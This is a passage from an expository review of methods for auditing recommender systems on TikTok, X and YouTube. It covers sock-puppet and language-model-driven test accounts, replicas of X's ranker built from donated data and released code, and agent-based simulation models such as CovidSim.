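Two people checked 113 of the model's labels for Solarova and colleagues and agreed with the model on the type of ad about 90% of the time. The researchers also ran two accounts that simulated an interest in politics, but dropped them from the analysis because both feeds had drifted into niche content, including AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics. The model sometimes mislabelled this content, and people found it hard to label too. Dropping the accounts was reasonable, but it removed a quarter of the accounts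 after the researchers had seen what the feeds contained.

In some audits, the same model chooses the account's actions and labels the results. If it mistakes a satirical video for a sincere one, the account may like the video and receive more like it, all of which the researcher then miscounts as sincere. Correcting the labels afterwards would fix the count, but the mistaken like would still have affected which videos the account was shown.

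The comparison itself needs a baseline. Solarova and colleagues wanted to know whether TikTok matched ads to teenagers' interests, which EU law forbids for ads that the platform is paid to show. They calculated:

profiling effect = share of ads that match the account's interest − share on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests

For the teenage account interested in beauty, 92% of the promotions that creators and brands had posted themselves were about beauty, against 6% for the other teenage accounts, a profiling effect of 86 percentage points. Most of these promotions had no advertising label, and the EU ban doesn't cover them. For the formal ads shown to adults, which TikTok may personalise, the effect was only 10 to 16 points. The teenage accounts received very few formal ads, and these did not consistently match the accounts' interests.

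This is good evidence that TikTok can serve closely matched, unlabelled advertising to an account with a child's date of birth. The size of the effect is less certain. Each account had one interest and liked every video that matched it, so a feed full of beauty videos, some of them promotional, was likely. There was also only one account for each combination of age and interest, and the significance tests treated each ad as independent even though all of an account's ads depend on the same history. More accounts of each kind would show how much of a difference comes from age and how much from chance variation between accounts.

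### Repeating TikTok audits after three years

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tested how well such findings last. They tried to repeat two audits, by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and took some measures from a third. They collected their data in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older audit. The replication took about nine person-months over five months.

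Much of that time went into reconstructing the earlier studies. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the other's link to its code was broken. The papers left out details such as how long an account should watch a video, and in places they contradicted the code. In one original test, the accounts had followed a sports event that was by now long over. Some of the earlier accounts had spent less time on the videos they were supposed to like than on other videos, which would have given the recommender the wrong signal. TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an ad and one in twenty was a livestream, and the structure of the web pages changed several times during the reconstruction.

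Mosnar and colleagues ran 17 scenarios on the website. Most compared a control account with a second account that differed in its location, watch time, likes or follows. Each account was meant to view 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In one scenario the two accounts behaved identically, which gave an estimate of how much identical replicas differ (the noise floor).

To compare two feeds, they took each pair of videos and calculated:

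similarity = hashtags the two videos share ÷ all the different hashtags on either video

Across all pairs, the feeds of the two identical accounts had an average similarity of about 10%, compared with 35% in the older study. The 10% measures how similar the hashtags were, not the share of videos the accounts had in common. Control accounts with the same setup in other scenarios averaged 11%, but individual pairs ranged from 2% to 28%, so a team with only one pair could have estimated the noise floor at almost any value in that range.

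The most striking change was in which actions shape the feed. The earlier audits had found that following a creator had the most influence, and that watching a video mattered about as much as liking it. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the most influence, ahead of following. They also found that replaying a video several times strengthened the effect, whereas the earlier teams had found that watching more than three-quarters of it added little.

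A check by the researchers gives regulators some reason to doubt that TikTok had rewritten its algorithm. EU data protection law lets users request the records a company holds about them, and the researchers did so for their accounts. TikTok's records matched the accounts' viewing almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that people had used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected.

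The accounts may therefore have clicked "follow" without the recommender receiving the signal. If so, the test compared watching with almost nothing, and it is weak evidence about the effect of a follow in the app. The researchers' own logs couldn't have revealed the problem, because the program did click the button. A missing entry in a data export doesn't prove that the recommender ignored the action, but anyone who relies on an account's likes or follows should check that they appear in the export before drawing conclusions.

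The choice of measure also affected how much location seemed to matter, from decisive on the strict measure to moderately important on a more lenient one. Mosnar and colleagues' second, lenient test counted two videos as similar if any hashtag on one matched or formed part of a hashtag on the other. A video tagged "cat" and one tagged "cutecat" score zero on the strict measure and 100% on the lenient one. On the strict measure, control accounts in the United States had a similarity of 25–38% with one another, and most comparisons involving accounts in other countries were around a tenth as high. On the lenient measure, the corresponding figures were 80–90% and about 65%.

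A third measure was the popularity of the videos, because a personalised feed should contain more niche videos with fewer views. When accounts watched a random selection of videos for longer, the average popularity of their feeds fell by only 2%, while the controls' fell by 38%. By this measure, extra watching seemed to make the feed less personalised. The finding that watching matters most comes from the lenient hashtag measure, on which the test and control feeds diverged by only one or two percentage points. The team repeated some scenarios and found no significant differences between the repeats, which is reassuring, but the effects are small for ranking a platform's signals.

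TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it had finished. In Italy the bans came so quickly that the team couldn't run the test at all. Detection can distort the results as well as reduce the number of accounts. TikTok flagged the German account as suspicious before the account had completed its sessions, and its feed was the only one that closely resembled the American feeds, perhaps because it had collected fewer videos. Most of the later bans hit accounts that only watched videos, so TikTok may already have been treating some scenarios with more suspicion than others during data collection. A platform could also show a suspected account different videos without banning it. Researchers should therefore report how many accounts they lost in each condition, and readers should be wary if the losses are uneven.

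### Language-model accounts on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had a language model decide how synthetic accounts responded to posts, instead of using a cruder rule such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. The accounts had 14 personas, each with demographic details based on census data and one of the Pew Research Center's political types for Americans. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each post and chose, in character, to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts divided their time between the For You feed and the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. They recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

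The purpose was to separate who the user is from what the user does. A real 60-year-old and a real 20-year-old behave differently, so a difference between their feeds combines X's response to their ages with its response to their behaviour. Morosini and colleagues gave all 80 accounts of a persona the same instructions and divided them into four conditions of 20. One was a baseline, and in each of the others they changed a single signal: location, age or gender. They define the platform's response to a signal as:

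Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Here π is the user's policy, the rule by which the user reacts to posts. S is the signal the platform can see, such as a stated age, and s₁ and s₀ are two values of it. Y is the outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in the feed, and E is the average over many accounts. In an invented example, accounts with a progressive persona receive 6% toxic posts when their stated age is 55 and 5% when it is 25, so the response to age for that persona is 1 percentage point.

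The policy stays fixed, but the actions vary with what X shows each account. If X sends the "older" accounts more political posts, the model will have more of them to like, and X will respond to those likes. The formula counts this feedback as part of the platform's response, which seems right because a real user would be subject to it too.

Averaged over all personas, the changed signals made little difference. Two of 18 effects were significant at the usual threshold, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the usual threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests found evidence of effects on all six outcomes. These effects differed in direction between personas, so they largely cancelled out in the average. With 20 accounts in each condition, Morosini and colleagues call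 this part of the analysis exploratory. The accounts never declared a gender, so the researchers changed the display name and assumed that X could infer gender from it. A null effect for gender might mean that X does not use gender or that it did not infer it.

GPT-4o may react to posts in ways that no real person would. Morosini and colleagues argue that any additive bias cancels when the two ages are compared. As with the charity's teenage and adult accounts, this works only if the error is the same at both ages. Suppose that X relies on stated age mainly when it has little other information about a user. Real people who seldom like anything might then receive 4% toxic posts at age 55 and 2% at 25, a gap of 2 points. The model likes posts far more often, which gives X plenty of other information, and its accounts receive 9% and 8.5%. That half-point gap is accurate for accounts that behave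 like the model, but it is only a quarter of the gap for the people the model imitates.

These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to take the problem seriously. The instructions required the model to do something active at least once every five posts, which may be much more often than a typical user does. The study's results also count against a constant bias. If the effect of a signal can change direction from one persona to another, it probably depends partly on how the user behaves. The difference between a language model and a person could then matter as much as the difference between two personas. The design can support the claim that X treated otherwise identical accounts differently because of a signal, but it can't show how large that difference is among real users.

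In the same study, posts in the For You feed were 39% more likely to be toxic than those in the Following feed, and 23% more likely to lean right, while left-leaning posts showed no significant increase. Toxic posts rose from a low base, from 3.9% of posts to about 5.4%. There is no reason to expect the model's bias to cancel out in this comparison, because its own likes helped to train the For You feed, as Morosini and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments with real users on X are a better guide to the levels. Morosini and colleagues also report that X temporarily locked some accounts, but they found no sign that the losses differed between conditions.

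### Accounts that follow every recommendation

Many YouTube audits have used an even simpler synthetic user. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) trained accounts on videos of one political leaning, then followed the "up next" recommendations to see whether they led to more radical videos. Such audits have tended to find that recommendations lead towards more partisan or conspiratorial material. Studies of real viewing, however, suggest that people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites.

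In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) ask why, if the algorithm favours extreme content, it doesn't drive people to consume it. They call this the amplification paradox and offer an answer using a small simulation with 600 users and 600 items on five political topics. Far-left and far-right items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. The recommender finds the ten users whose past choices are most similar to the current user's and offers 20 items based on what those ten chose.

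When the simulated users pick at random from the list, as a bot might, they drift towards the extremes. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users pick according to how much the items appeal to them, the drift has little effect on what they consume, because most people don't want the niche items the recommender offers. On average they choose less extreme content than they would have from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

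Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used one set of parameters and compared their model to an existence proof. It shows that the audits and the viewing studies could both be right, but not that this happens on YouTube. The drift depends on how niche the content is, not on its politics, so they would expect a similar pattern for videos about Japanese carpentry.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested the question on the live platform. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: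 take the top video in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers then calculated:

user's preference = partisanship of the person's own path − partisanship of the path that follows recommendations

Under all three rules, the accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the people they had started out imitating. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. An ordinary audit would have recorded only what accounts watched when following recommendations, and any partisan viewing would have appeared to be caused by the algorithm.

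In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

The study is limited to desktop viewing after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019. It scores whole channels instead of individual videos, and its accounts watched months' worth of videos in two or three days. The person's "own" path probably includes videos that YouTube recommended at the time, so the subtraction compares a mixture of choice and recommendation with recommendation alone. The average result also doesn't rule out that the recommender leads some people towards more extreme videos.

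TikTok serves the next video whether or not the user asks for it, so the closest equivalent to following every recommendation is to watch every video to the end, even when a real teenager would get bored and swipe away.

### Imitating particular people

Replaying a person's viewing history can't show how they would react to a video they never saw. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this by training a model to predict how a particular person would react to new videos. They recorded what people watched on short-video apps and for how long, had an AI interviewer ask them about their tastes, and trained the model on the results.

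The data came from two people and 1,719 videos. For the first person, the trained model's predictions of watch time were off by 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 seconds for an untrained language model. The trained model's average error was still slightly larger than this person's median watch time of 5.0 seconds. For the second person, training reduced the average error only from 19.09 seconds to 19.08, although a relative measure of error improved more.

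Zhao and colleagues then ran the trained models on Bilibili, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and Kuaishou. On Bilibili, the variety of subjects in the feed fell by 20% for one persona and 40% for the other over 800 videos. To see how easily a user could escape a narrow feed, they reversed each persona's viewing habits after 400 videos and measured how much the mix of subjects changed. They don't describe a comparison account that kept its original habits, so some of the change might have happened without the reversal.

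The recordings also provide a check on other audits. The two people liked 6.5% of the videos they watched. In the study by Pecher and colleagues, accounts seeded with both cooking and a polarising subject liked nearly all the videos of interest, which came to make up about 70% of their feed. Two people on different apps are a weak benchmark, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss, especially in a study of how a recommender responds to signals of interest.

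Using new accounts may also distort the results, but it is unclear in which direction. A new account has no older interests to compete with the one the researcher assigns, so its feed might narrow faster than a real user's. Pecher and colleagues suggest that TikTok may instead experiment more with newcomers, which would make the feed narrow more slowly. Solarova and colleagues recommend using older accounts, and point out that real adolescents usually have several overlapping interests. Researchers who can't imitate real users closely can still include some accounts that rarely like anything, some with several interests and some that are months old, and then report whether the finding holds for all of them.

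## Rebuilding a recommender from published code or donated data

Even a realistic synthetic account does not change the company's ranking rule, so an outsider who wants to test a different one needs a rebuilt recommender.

Builders can recreate a recommender from donated data or from code that the company has published. With donated data, they collect records of what real users saw and did, train a model to predict users' reactions, and rank posts by its predictions. These records contain real behaviour, but builders have to guess the company's rules. Published code contains some of those rules, but usually not the users' histories or the model that is running today. Much of the evidence on both methods concerns Twitter, now X, which according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026) was the first very large platform to publish its recommender code in such detail.

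### Training a feed on donated records

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, simulated a Twitter-like platform to find out how much an audit's design determines its result. Their findings describe Twitter before 2024, but the method would work for any feed whose users can donate their records.

Volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded every tweet in their timelines and whether they liked or retweeted it. Between October 2022 and January 2024, 739 active users supplied 16.7 million impressions, each being one tweet shown to one user. They liked 91,129 of these, about one in 183, and retweeted 20,724.

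Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used these records to train two models, one for likes and one for retweets. Each model combines many small decision trees. The most influential inputs included the tweet's age, the average length of its words, and how closely its author resembled the authors whose tweets the user had recently liked. All the inputs were public, so the models could also make predictions for people who had never installed the add-on. The researchers chose 6,363 such accounts from a database of French political discussion.

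Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days in March 2023, at hours that matched the volunteers' habits. The program gathered what the user's followed accounts had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours and gave each tweet a score:

engagement score = probability of a like + probability of a retweet

It then produced two feeds for the same user, one with the highest scores first and one with the newest tweets first. Both feeds showed each author only once. The number of tweets the user read came from 256,000 real sessions, which had a median of 30 tweets. To limit the work, the researchers collected tweets from 95,778 accounts, which included about two-thirds of the accounts an average simulated user followed.

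### How an audit's settings change its result

In this simulation, the researchers could repeat an audit with different settings, such as the number of accounts a synthetic account follows, and see how the result changed. An earlier Twitter audit had used accounts that followed 55 to 59 others, but three-quarters of real users followed more than 150, and a third followed more than a thousand.

| Accounts followed | Median age of tweets, newest first | Median age of tweets, ranked by engagement | Gap |
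|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours | 2.02 hours |
| As many as real users follow | 47 minutes | 4.52 hours | 3.74 hours |

An auditor whose test accounts follow few others would find that ranking by engagement shows users tweets about two hours older than a chronological feed does, when the figure under realistic conditions is almost twice that. Nearly all of the error is in the chronological feed, where someone who follows fifty accounts soon reaches tweets from hours ago but someone who follows a thousand always has something new to read. The age of tweets in the engagement feed hardly depends on how many accounts a user follows, so comparing the two feeds doesn't cancel the error.

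Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write in one place that accounts with few follows may overestimate the difference between the two feeds, but in another that the difference grows as an account follows more people. The figures for age support the second remark, and their figures for the variety of authors seem to support it too. The engagement feed is less varied than the chronological feed, and its relative variety tends to fall as users follow more accounts, so an account with few follows would again understate the difference.

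Short sessions distort the result in the other direction. The gap in age is about 4.1 hours with ten tweets per session and about 3.4 hours with fifty. An audit of the top ten tweets would find the engagement feed 40% less varied than the chronological one, compared with 30% at realistic session lengths. An audit with few follows and short sessions might come close to the right answer by luck, because the two errors would partly cancel.

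### Comparing the simulation with Twitter's own experiment

Few builders of a replica have a published experiment from the company to compare it with. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had one, the internal study in which Huszár and colleagues measured how Twitter's ranking affected the reach of politicians. It drew on an experiment of several years with nearly two million users. Huszár and colleagues compared the ranked timeline with a chronological one, using a measure that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti copied:

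amplification = (users who saw at least one of the tweets in the ranked feed ÷ users who saw at least one in the chronological feed) − 1

Twitter's study found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the number of people reached.

Across all users, ranking by engagement in the simulation also favoured the right, showing tweets from far-right members of the French parliament about 70% more often than the chronological feed did. But the pattern changed when the researchers divided users by their own politics. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist LREM. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti concluded that ranking by engagement "merely favors content aligned with users' ideological preferences".

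"Merely" is too strong, because far-left users also saw about twice as many tweets from some far-right politicians. The researchers attribute this to a shared hostility to elites. Still, the simulation shows that a ranking with no rule about politics can produce an overall advantage for one side. A regulator who saw only the overall figure might wrongly infer that someone designed the ranking to favour the right. The simulation can't show whether the right's actual advantage on Twitter arose this way.

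The result also depended on the measure. Under the engagement ranking, about 10% fewer far-left users saw any tweet from members of the far-left party LFI, but far-left users as a group saw 34% more of those tweets. An auditor could therefore honestly report either that the ranking suppressed the party or that it promoted it.

In this known-answer test, the simulation reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size. Its amplification figures for the general population ranged from 11.8% to 107.8%, while Twitter's study consistently found more than 100% and as much as 153.1%, so the two ranges barely overlap.

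Some of the mismatch may come from differences in date and users, since Twitter published its study in 2021 and the simulated users were politically active French accounts in 2023. The researchers say it may also come from parts of the real recommender that their replica lacked.

### Why predicting likes is not enough

The models predicted reactions well. The model for likes scored 86.3%, where 100% means ranking every tweet a person liked above every tweet they didn't. The model for retweets scored 77.6% on the equivalent scale. These scores measure how well the models predict users' reactions, but a feed also depends on what the company does with its predictions, which the models could not learn.

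Twitter combined its predictions with rules that engineers wrote by hand. One rule gave each account a reputation score based partly on its age and number of followers. A rule like this could have ranked tweets by members of parliament above equally likeable tweets from ordinary accounts.

Twitter also injected tweets from accounts the user did not follow. The simulated feed contained only what followed accounts had posted or retweeted, so a politician's tweet could reach a user who did not follow the politician only if an account that user followed had retweeted it. This difference probably matters a great deal for a measure that counts how many people saw at least one tweet.

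The real recommender also used many more signals than the replica. The volunteers' records contained too few replies and other reactions to train on, so the replica counted only likes and retweets and weighted them equally. The replica also had no feedback. Each session was independent, so a simulated user who liked a politician's tweet on Monday was no more likely to see that politician on Tuesday.

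Any model trained on donated feeds is also trained on little information about the posts that the platform passed over. The volunteers could react only to tweets that Twitter had shown them, but a rebuilt recommender may give high ranks to tweets that Twitter had not. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked for this problem by confirming that the tweets in their simulated feeds closely resembled the training data, and other builders should do the same.

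They also state that they did not train the models to replicate Twitter's recommender. They used the replica to see how an audit's results change with its settings. That purpose allows much larger errors in the replica than estimating how much Twitter amplified a party would.

### X's code releases from 2023 to 2026

Published code can supply some of the missing rules. X first released code for its recommender on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said the release would let any interested person work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. The code showed the steps of the ranking, and an accompanying file gave the weight of each predicted reaction, including 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like.

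*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an article from New York University's CSMaP, reported soon after the code's release that key parameters, the model's inputs and its learned numbers were absent or abstracted. The article also shows how easily people misread such a file, since it said that a reply was worth 27 retweets when the published weights made it worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned that platforms change their weights often, and noted that the file had already changed once since its release.

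According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2023 repository has received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. Musk had said that the live algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The transformer-based code was released in January 2026 in a separate, rewritten repository, and Musk promised a new version every four weeks, PPC Land reported. The runnable pipeline followed in May.

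The release of 13 August 2026 made the codebase roughly 10 to 15 times its previous size, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that the release included the working ranking weights and the code that filters posts. According to the Russian headline, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the new weights, counts about sixty predictions in the score.

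"Weight" has two meanings here, and a company can publish one kind of weight without the other. A ranking weight is a number X chooses to set how much a reply counts. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its estimate of how likely a reply is.

### How one changed weight reverses two posts

X has kept the weighted sum of predicted reactions through all these releases. The like weight is still 0.5, but the reply weight published in August 2026 is 5.0, down from 13.5.

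Suppose X's model predicts that a user has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 2% chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 50% and 0.5%. Leaving out all other reactions, the scores are:

| Reply weight | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.02 = 0.370 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.3175 | A |
| 5.0 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5.0 × 0.02 = 0.200 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 5.0 × 0.005 = 0.275 | B |

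Under the old reply weight, the post that starts a conversation ranks above the post that people like and scroll past. The new weight reverses that order, as would any reply weight below 10. Someone who rebuilt the feed in September 2026 with the 2023 file would therefore put the two posts in the wrong order.

The values in a replica also need to match the date of the data, but a publication date doesn't show when a company began to use a value. A researcher with donated feeds from early 2026 could not tell from the two files whether to rank them with a value of 13.5, 5.0 or something in between.

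### What an outsider can copy from the code

Before Bekavac and Mayer's audit, hardly anyone had systematically inspected a recommender's source code. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits that found only one study of source code, and that study concerned news apps. Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version of X's older repository, which has about 615,000 lines.

The researchers started with the code that assembles the finished timeline, rather than reading the published code from the beginning. They traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, and set aside any code that the live product could not reach. They recorded 13 dead ends, where running code depended on something that X had not released.

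They also sorted components by how much an outsider can inspect. The last column below adds what a builder could reasonably do in each case.

| What the release contains | Example | What a builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and its numbers | A filter that drops posts older than 48 hours | Copy it exactly |
| The logic without the live numbers | 30 ranking weights, all set to 0.0 | Try a range of values and report how the result changes |
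| A request to an outside service | The ranking model, or the "spam" label from X's language model, Grok | Train a substitute and measure its errors |
| A name only | A list of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes into feeds | Leave it out and say so |

A release of this kind may reveal little. Every ranking weight in the published code is zero, so every post's weighted score is zero and the code can't put posts in order. By default, the code also multiplies the score of a reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75 twice, which leaves 56% of it. But X can override these defaults, and the release doesn't show whether it does.

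Published code can also be out of date. The 2023 releases multiplied the scores of posts by authors with a paid blue checkmark, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 version, these boosts are either gone or left in code that no longer runs. A replica that included them would simulate a mechanism X has apparently abandoned, and a regulator who relied on it might accuse X of still using them. The ranking model still takes the checkmark as an input, but the code doesn't show whether it raises or lowers a post's score.

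Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the 2026 repository. The August release gives values for the ranking weights, which fills one of the largest gaps they identified in the older code. Other gaps probably remain. *What's missing*, an unsigned online guide to the August release, lists as missing the live model's learned parameters, the prompts for the system that labels posts, the advertising auction and several cut-offs for harmful content. This list needs to be checked against the repository before anyone relies on it.

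The new architecture also makes the code less informative. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from a German media research institute, points out that earlier versions contained references to Musk's posts and to Republicans and Democrats. The institute argues that any preference now sits inside the trained model. In its account, the model has learned to favor posts with many reactions, and right-wing and populist accounts attract a disproportionate share of those reactions. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody can confirm it by reading the code. A researcher would have to run the model on posts that differ only in their politics and compare the scores. The pre-trained model from May makes such a test possible, though the result would apply to the live model only if the two behave alike.

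Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is what X runs. A tool the company introduced in August may help a little. It lets users who have posted at least ten times in the past month download a file that shows whether X has labeled their account or posts. If volunteers donated these files, a researcher could check whether the published filters give the same posts the same labels. That would test the filters but not the order of the feed.

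### Using the rebuilt ranker to test a redesign

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) used the 2023 code to forecast whether a different scoring rule would reduce the exposure of posts that link to unreliable websites. A regulator would need this kind of forecast before ordering a redesign.

X had not released its trained model, so Li and Gao trained their own, using the same type of neural network and posts from the 2024 US election. X's ranker used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post, while theirs used 18 about the account, the post and the time of day. Their model predicted replies, retweets, likes and quotes (reposts with a comment). They used X's published weights for the first three and chose 2.0 for quotes, because the release had no equivalent weight. The simulation then gave each post exposure in proportion to its score.

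Li and Gao argue that X's formula is weak because it adds up predicted engagements, so enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of replies. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of combined replies, retweets and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on posts linking to mainstream news. Li and Gao propose a gate that multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1, which falls when the model predicts few replies and quotes. At one fairly strict setting, the gate cut low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8%.

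Changing the weights worked much less well than the gate. Of 2,083 combinations, 74% widened the gap in favour of low-credibility posts, and only 1% reduced it by at least half as much as the gate did. Li and Gao also tried X's new weights, with 5.0 for both replies and quotes. The gap did not change significantly, and the order of posts stayed almost the same (correlation of 0.995).

This is consistent with the example of posts A and B, which differ sharply in the reactions they attract. When posts that attract many replies also attract many likes, changing the reply weight moves few of them. But the replica may exaggerate how stable the order is. For the low-credibility posts in the matched comparison, it predicted on average a 49% chance of a like and a 24% chance of a reply, or about two likes for every reply. Those posts actually drew five likes for every reply. After the cut, replies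 still contribute almost five times as much to the score as likes do at the predicted ratio, but they would contribute only about twice as much at the real ratio, so likes would affect the order more.

Li and Gao's predictions are also far too high to be the chance that one viewer reacts, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's volunteers liked about 0.5% of the tweets they saw. They look more like the chance that a post gets any likes at all. Li and Gao's ranker gives each post the same score for everyone, whereas X scores it separately for each user, so the ranker replicates X's scoring formula more than anyone's personal feed.

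Li and Gao compared the simulation with real data on four measures of engagement, including the number of replies, and found no significant differences. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they had already tuned the simulation to match reply counts. A better test used the number of times X had shown each of 18,884 posts, which they had not used for tuning. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of the exposure in the simulation and 20.6% on X. However, the simulation spread exposure too evenly, giving the top tenth of posts 82.5% of it, compared with 98.1% on X.

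This test supports the replica's account of how X distributed attention under the old rule. But the forecast is about a new rule, and a model can match the existing totals for reasons that would no longer hold under that rule. Li and Gao kept the ranker and the users' behaviour fixed, and describe their result as an immediate effect, not a long-term one. If posts needed replies to reach a large audience, people would try harder to provoke replies. Li and Gao expect the gate to be harder to manipulate because replies take more effort than likes, but people can now use a language model to write replies with very little effort.

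The gate might not reduce falsehoods either. When a language model rated the claims in 400 posts, the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than the others. A regulator could cite the study as a reason to try the gate on unreliable sources, but not as evidence that it would reduce false claims.

X's cut to the reply weight could provide a stricter test of a rebuilt ranker. With donated feeds from before and after the change, a builder could predict how the order should shift and then check. The builder would need to know when X made the change and what else it altered at the same time, since it has also replaced the ranking model. Bekavac and Mayer recommend that platforms release the live values of their parameters, mark which code is in use, and publish new versions as the live system changes. They suggest that researchers use the gaps in X's release as a list of specific requests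 under the Digital Services Act. A dated history of the ranking weights would be a sensible addition to that list.

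## Agent-based models with hand-written rules

Li and Gao kept users' behaviour fixed when they tested their new scoring rule. A researcher who wants to know what happens once people react to a change, and to each other's reactions, must also simulate the people. Agent-based models do this. In the traditional kind, the simulated people, or agents, follow rules the researcher wrote by hand.

### Building, calibrating and running a model

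The researcher first decides what each agent is like. In a model of a video app, an agent might have an age, some interests and a list of friends. The researcher then writes rules for what the feed shows, what makes an agent share a video and in what order the agents act. The order matters because an agent who opens the app in the evening can see what others shared that morning.

The program then moves forward in steps, perhaps a day at a time, and the researcher records the collective result. Most models involve chance, so two runs with the same settings differ. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, a COVID-19 modelling study, ran each scenario 50 times with a million simulated people and reported the median.

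Some rules contain numbers that nobody has measured, such as the chance that someone who sees a harmful post will share it. In calibration, the researcher adjusts these numbers until the simulation matches known data.

When a model's output closely matches real data, its rules could have produced that data, but other rules might have done so too. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, write that such models provide sufficient explanations, not necessary ones. They mention Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which segregated neighbourhoods emerge from individuals' dislike of living near the other group. The model seemed to suggest that segregation arises naturally, but it left out structural racism and redlining (the refusal of loans in certain neighbourhoods), which could produce a similar pattern.

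### Two models of harmful sharing

In an invented example, 10% of an app's users share at least one harmful post each week, and the average user sees 20 such posts. A regulator wants to know what would happen if the app showed people half as many. Two researchers build models to find out.

In the *exposure model*, sharing is proportional to what people see:

chance of sharing = 0.5% × harmful posts seen

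At 20 posts, this gives 10%. In the *views model*, 10% of users already hold views that lead them to share harmful posts, and will find some to share however few the feed shows them. The other 90% never share any.

Both models match the data perfectly, but if the app halves exposure, sharing falls to 5% in the exposure model and stays at 10% in the views model. The researcher using the exposure model would therefore recommend the change, and the other would call it useless. More weeks of data at 10% wouldn't show which model is right, because both already fit that figure.

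The regulator may not be able to tell the exposure model from the views model by comparing users who see many harmful posts with users who see few. If half of users see 10 a week and the other half see 30, the exposure model gives sharing rates of 5% and 15%. But a recommender shows people more of what they like, so users with harmful views will tend to be in the heavily exposed half. If three-quarters of them are, the views model gives the same two rates.

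| | Exposure model | Views model |
|---|---|---|
| All users now | 10% | 10% |
| Users who see 10 harmful posts | 5% | 5% |
| Users who see 30 harmful posts | 15% | 15% |
| All users after exposure is halved | 5% | 10% |

To tell the models apart, the regulator needs data in which exposure changed for some reason other than users' tastes. The best source would be an experiment in which the app showed fewer harmful posts to a randomly chosen group of users.

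Epidemic modellers ran into the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) varied four uncertain assumptions in a simulation of the virus's spread. Several combinations gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions but very different estimates of how many people had been infected or were immune. A government that wanted to know how close its population was to immunity couldn't have trusted a model just because it matched the deaths and admissions.

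### CovidSim and the UK's pandemic policy

CovidSim, developed at Imperial College London, is probably the best-known model of this kind to reach decision-makers. It places simulated people on a map according to population density and has them meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Imperial researchers used it in their March 2020 "Report 9" to compare measures such as closing schools and quarantining households. According to *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021), the model played an important role in moving UK policy from herd immunity towards suppressing the virus.

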